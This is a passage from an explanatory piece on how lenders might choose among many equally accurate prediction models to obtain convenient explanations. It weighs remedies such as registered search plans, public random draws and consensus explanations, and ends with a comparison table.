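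Chou and colleagues suggest using publicly available, general-purpose models with fixed versions, since these have fewer settings to adjust. Developers would still have some choice. For one such model, TabPFN, Chou and colleagues tried between 16 and 144 combinations of settings and data choices per dataset.

If a lender draws one of its good models at random, each is equally likely to be chosen. If 5% of them give the explanation the lender wants, it has a 5% chance of getting that explanation, instead of being able to pick it every time. The explanations people receive would then tend to reflect what is common among the good models. But the lender could repeat the draw until it liked the result. To prevent this, the lender could number its good models, publish the list, and let a later public lottery pick one.

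If the lender draws a model at random, an applicant whose decision depends on the draw may also reasonably object to being refused by lottery. Drawing a new model for each application would be worse in one respect, because two identical applicants could get different decisions on the same day. And if the lender draws from all the good models, it may pass over one that discriminates less.

Combining the two approaches avoids some of these problems. The lender could first exclude models that fail published standards for accuracy, fairness and simplicity, then draw one at random from the rest. It would still select for those qualities but have less room to choose a model because its explanation is convenient. The lender could still influence the result through the standards it sets and the models it trains, so it should register both before the draw.

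### Matching the remedy to the system

| Remedy | Best suited to | Main cost | What the developer can still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered search plan | Expert evidence and other one-off analyses | Less freedom to respond to surprises in the data | The plan, especially after a private search |
| Dated versions | Deployed models that change often | Storing models, code and inputs | Each version before deployment |
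| Range of explanations | Reports to regulators and researchers, for models that are easy to search | Computation, and little help to applicants | Model class and tolerance, unless someone else sets them |
| Consensus explanation | Research and audits of linear models or random forests | Many statements withheld | Model class and tolerance |
| Average of many models | Neural networks whose explanations vary with the seed | More computing and less readable models | Which models to include |
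| Reconcile | Disputes about predictions, with plenty of fresh data | Corrections that complicate the model | The rival model, and the explanation |
| Fixed selection rule | Routine retraining with a stable objective | Fairer or simpler models lost in near-ties | The rule and the candidates |
| Random draw among good models | Systems with many acceptable models and a public draw | Decisions that depend on luck | The standards and the candidates |
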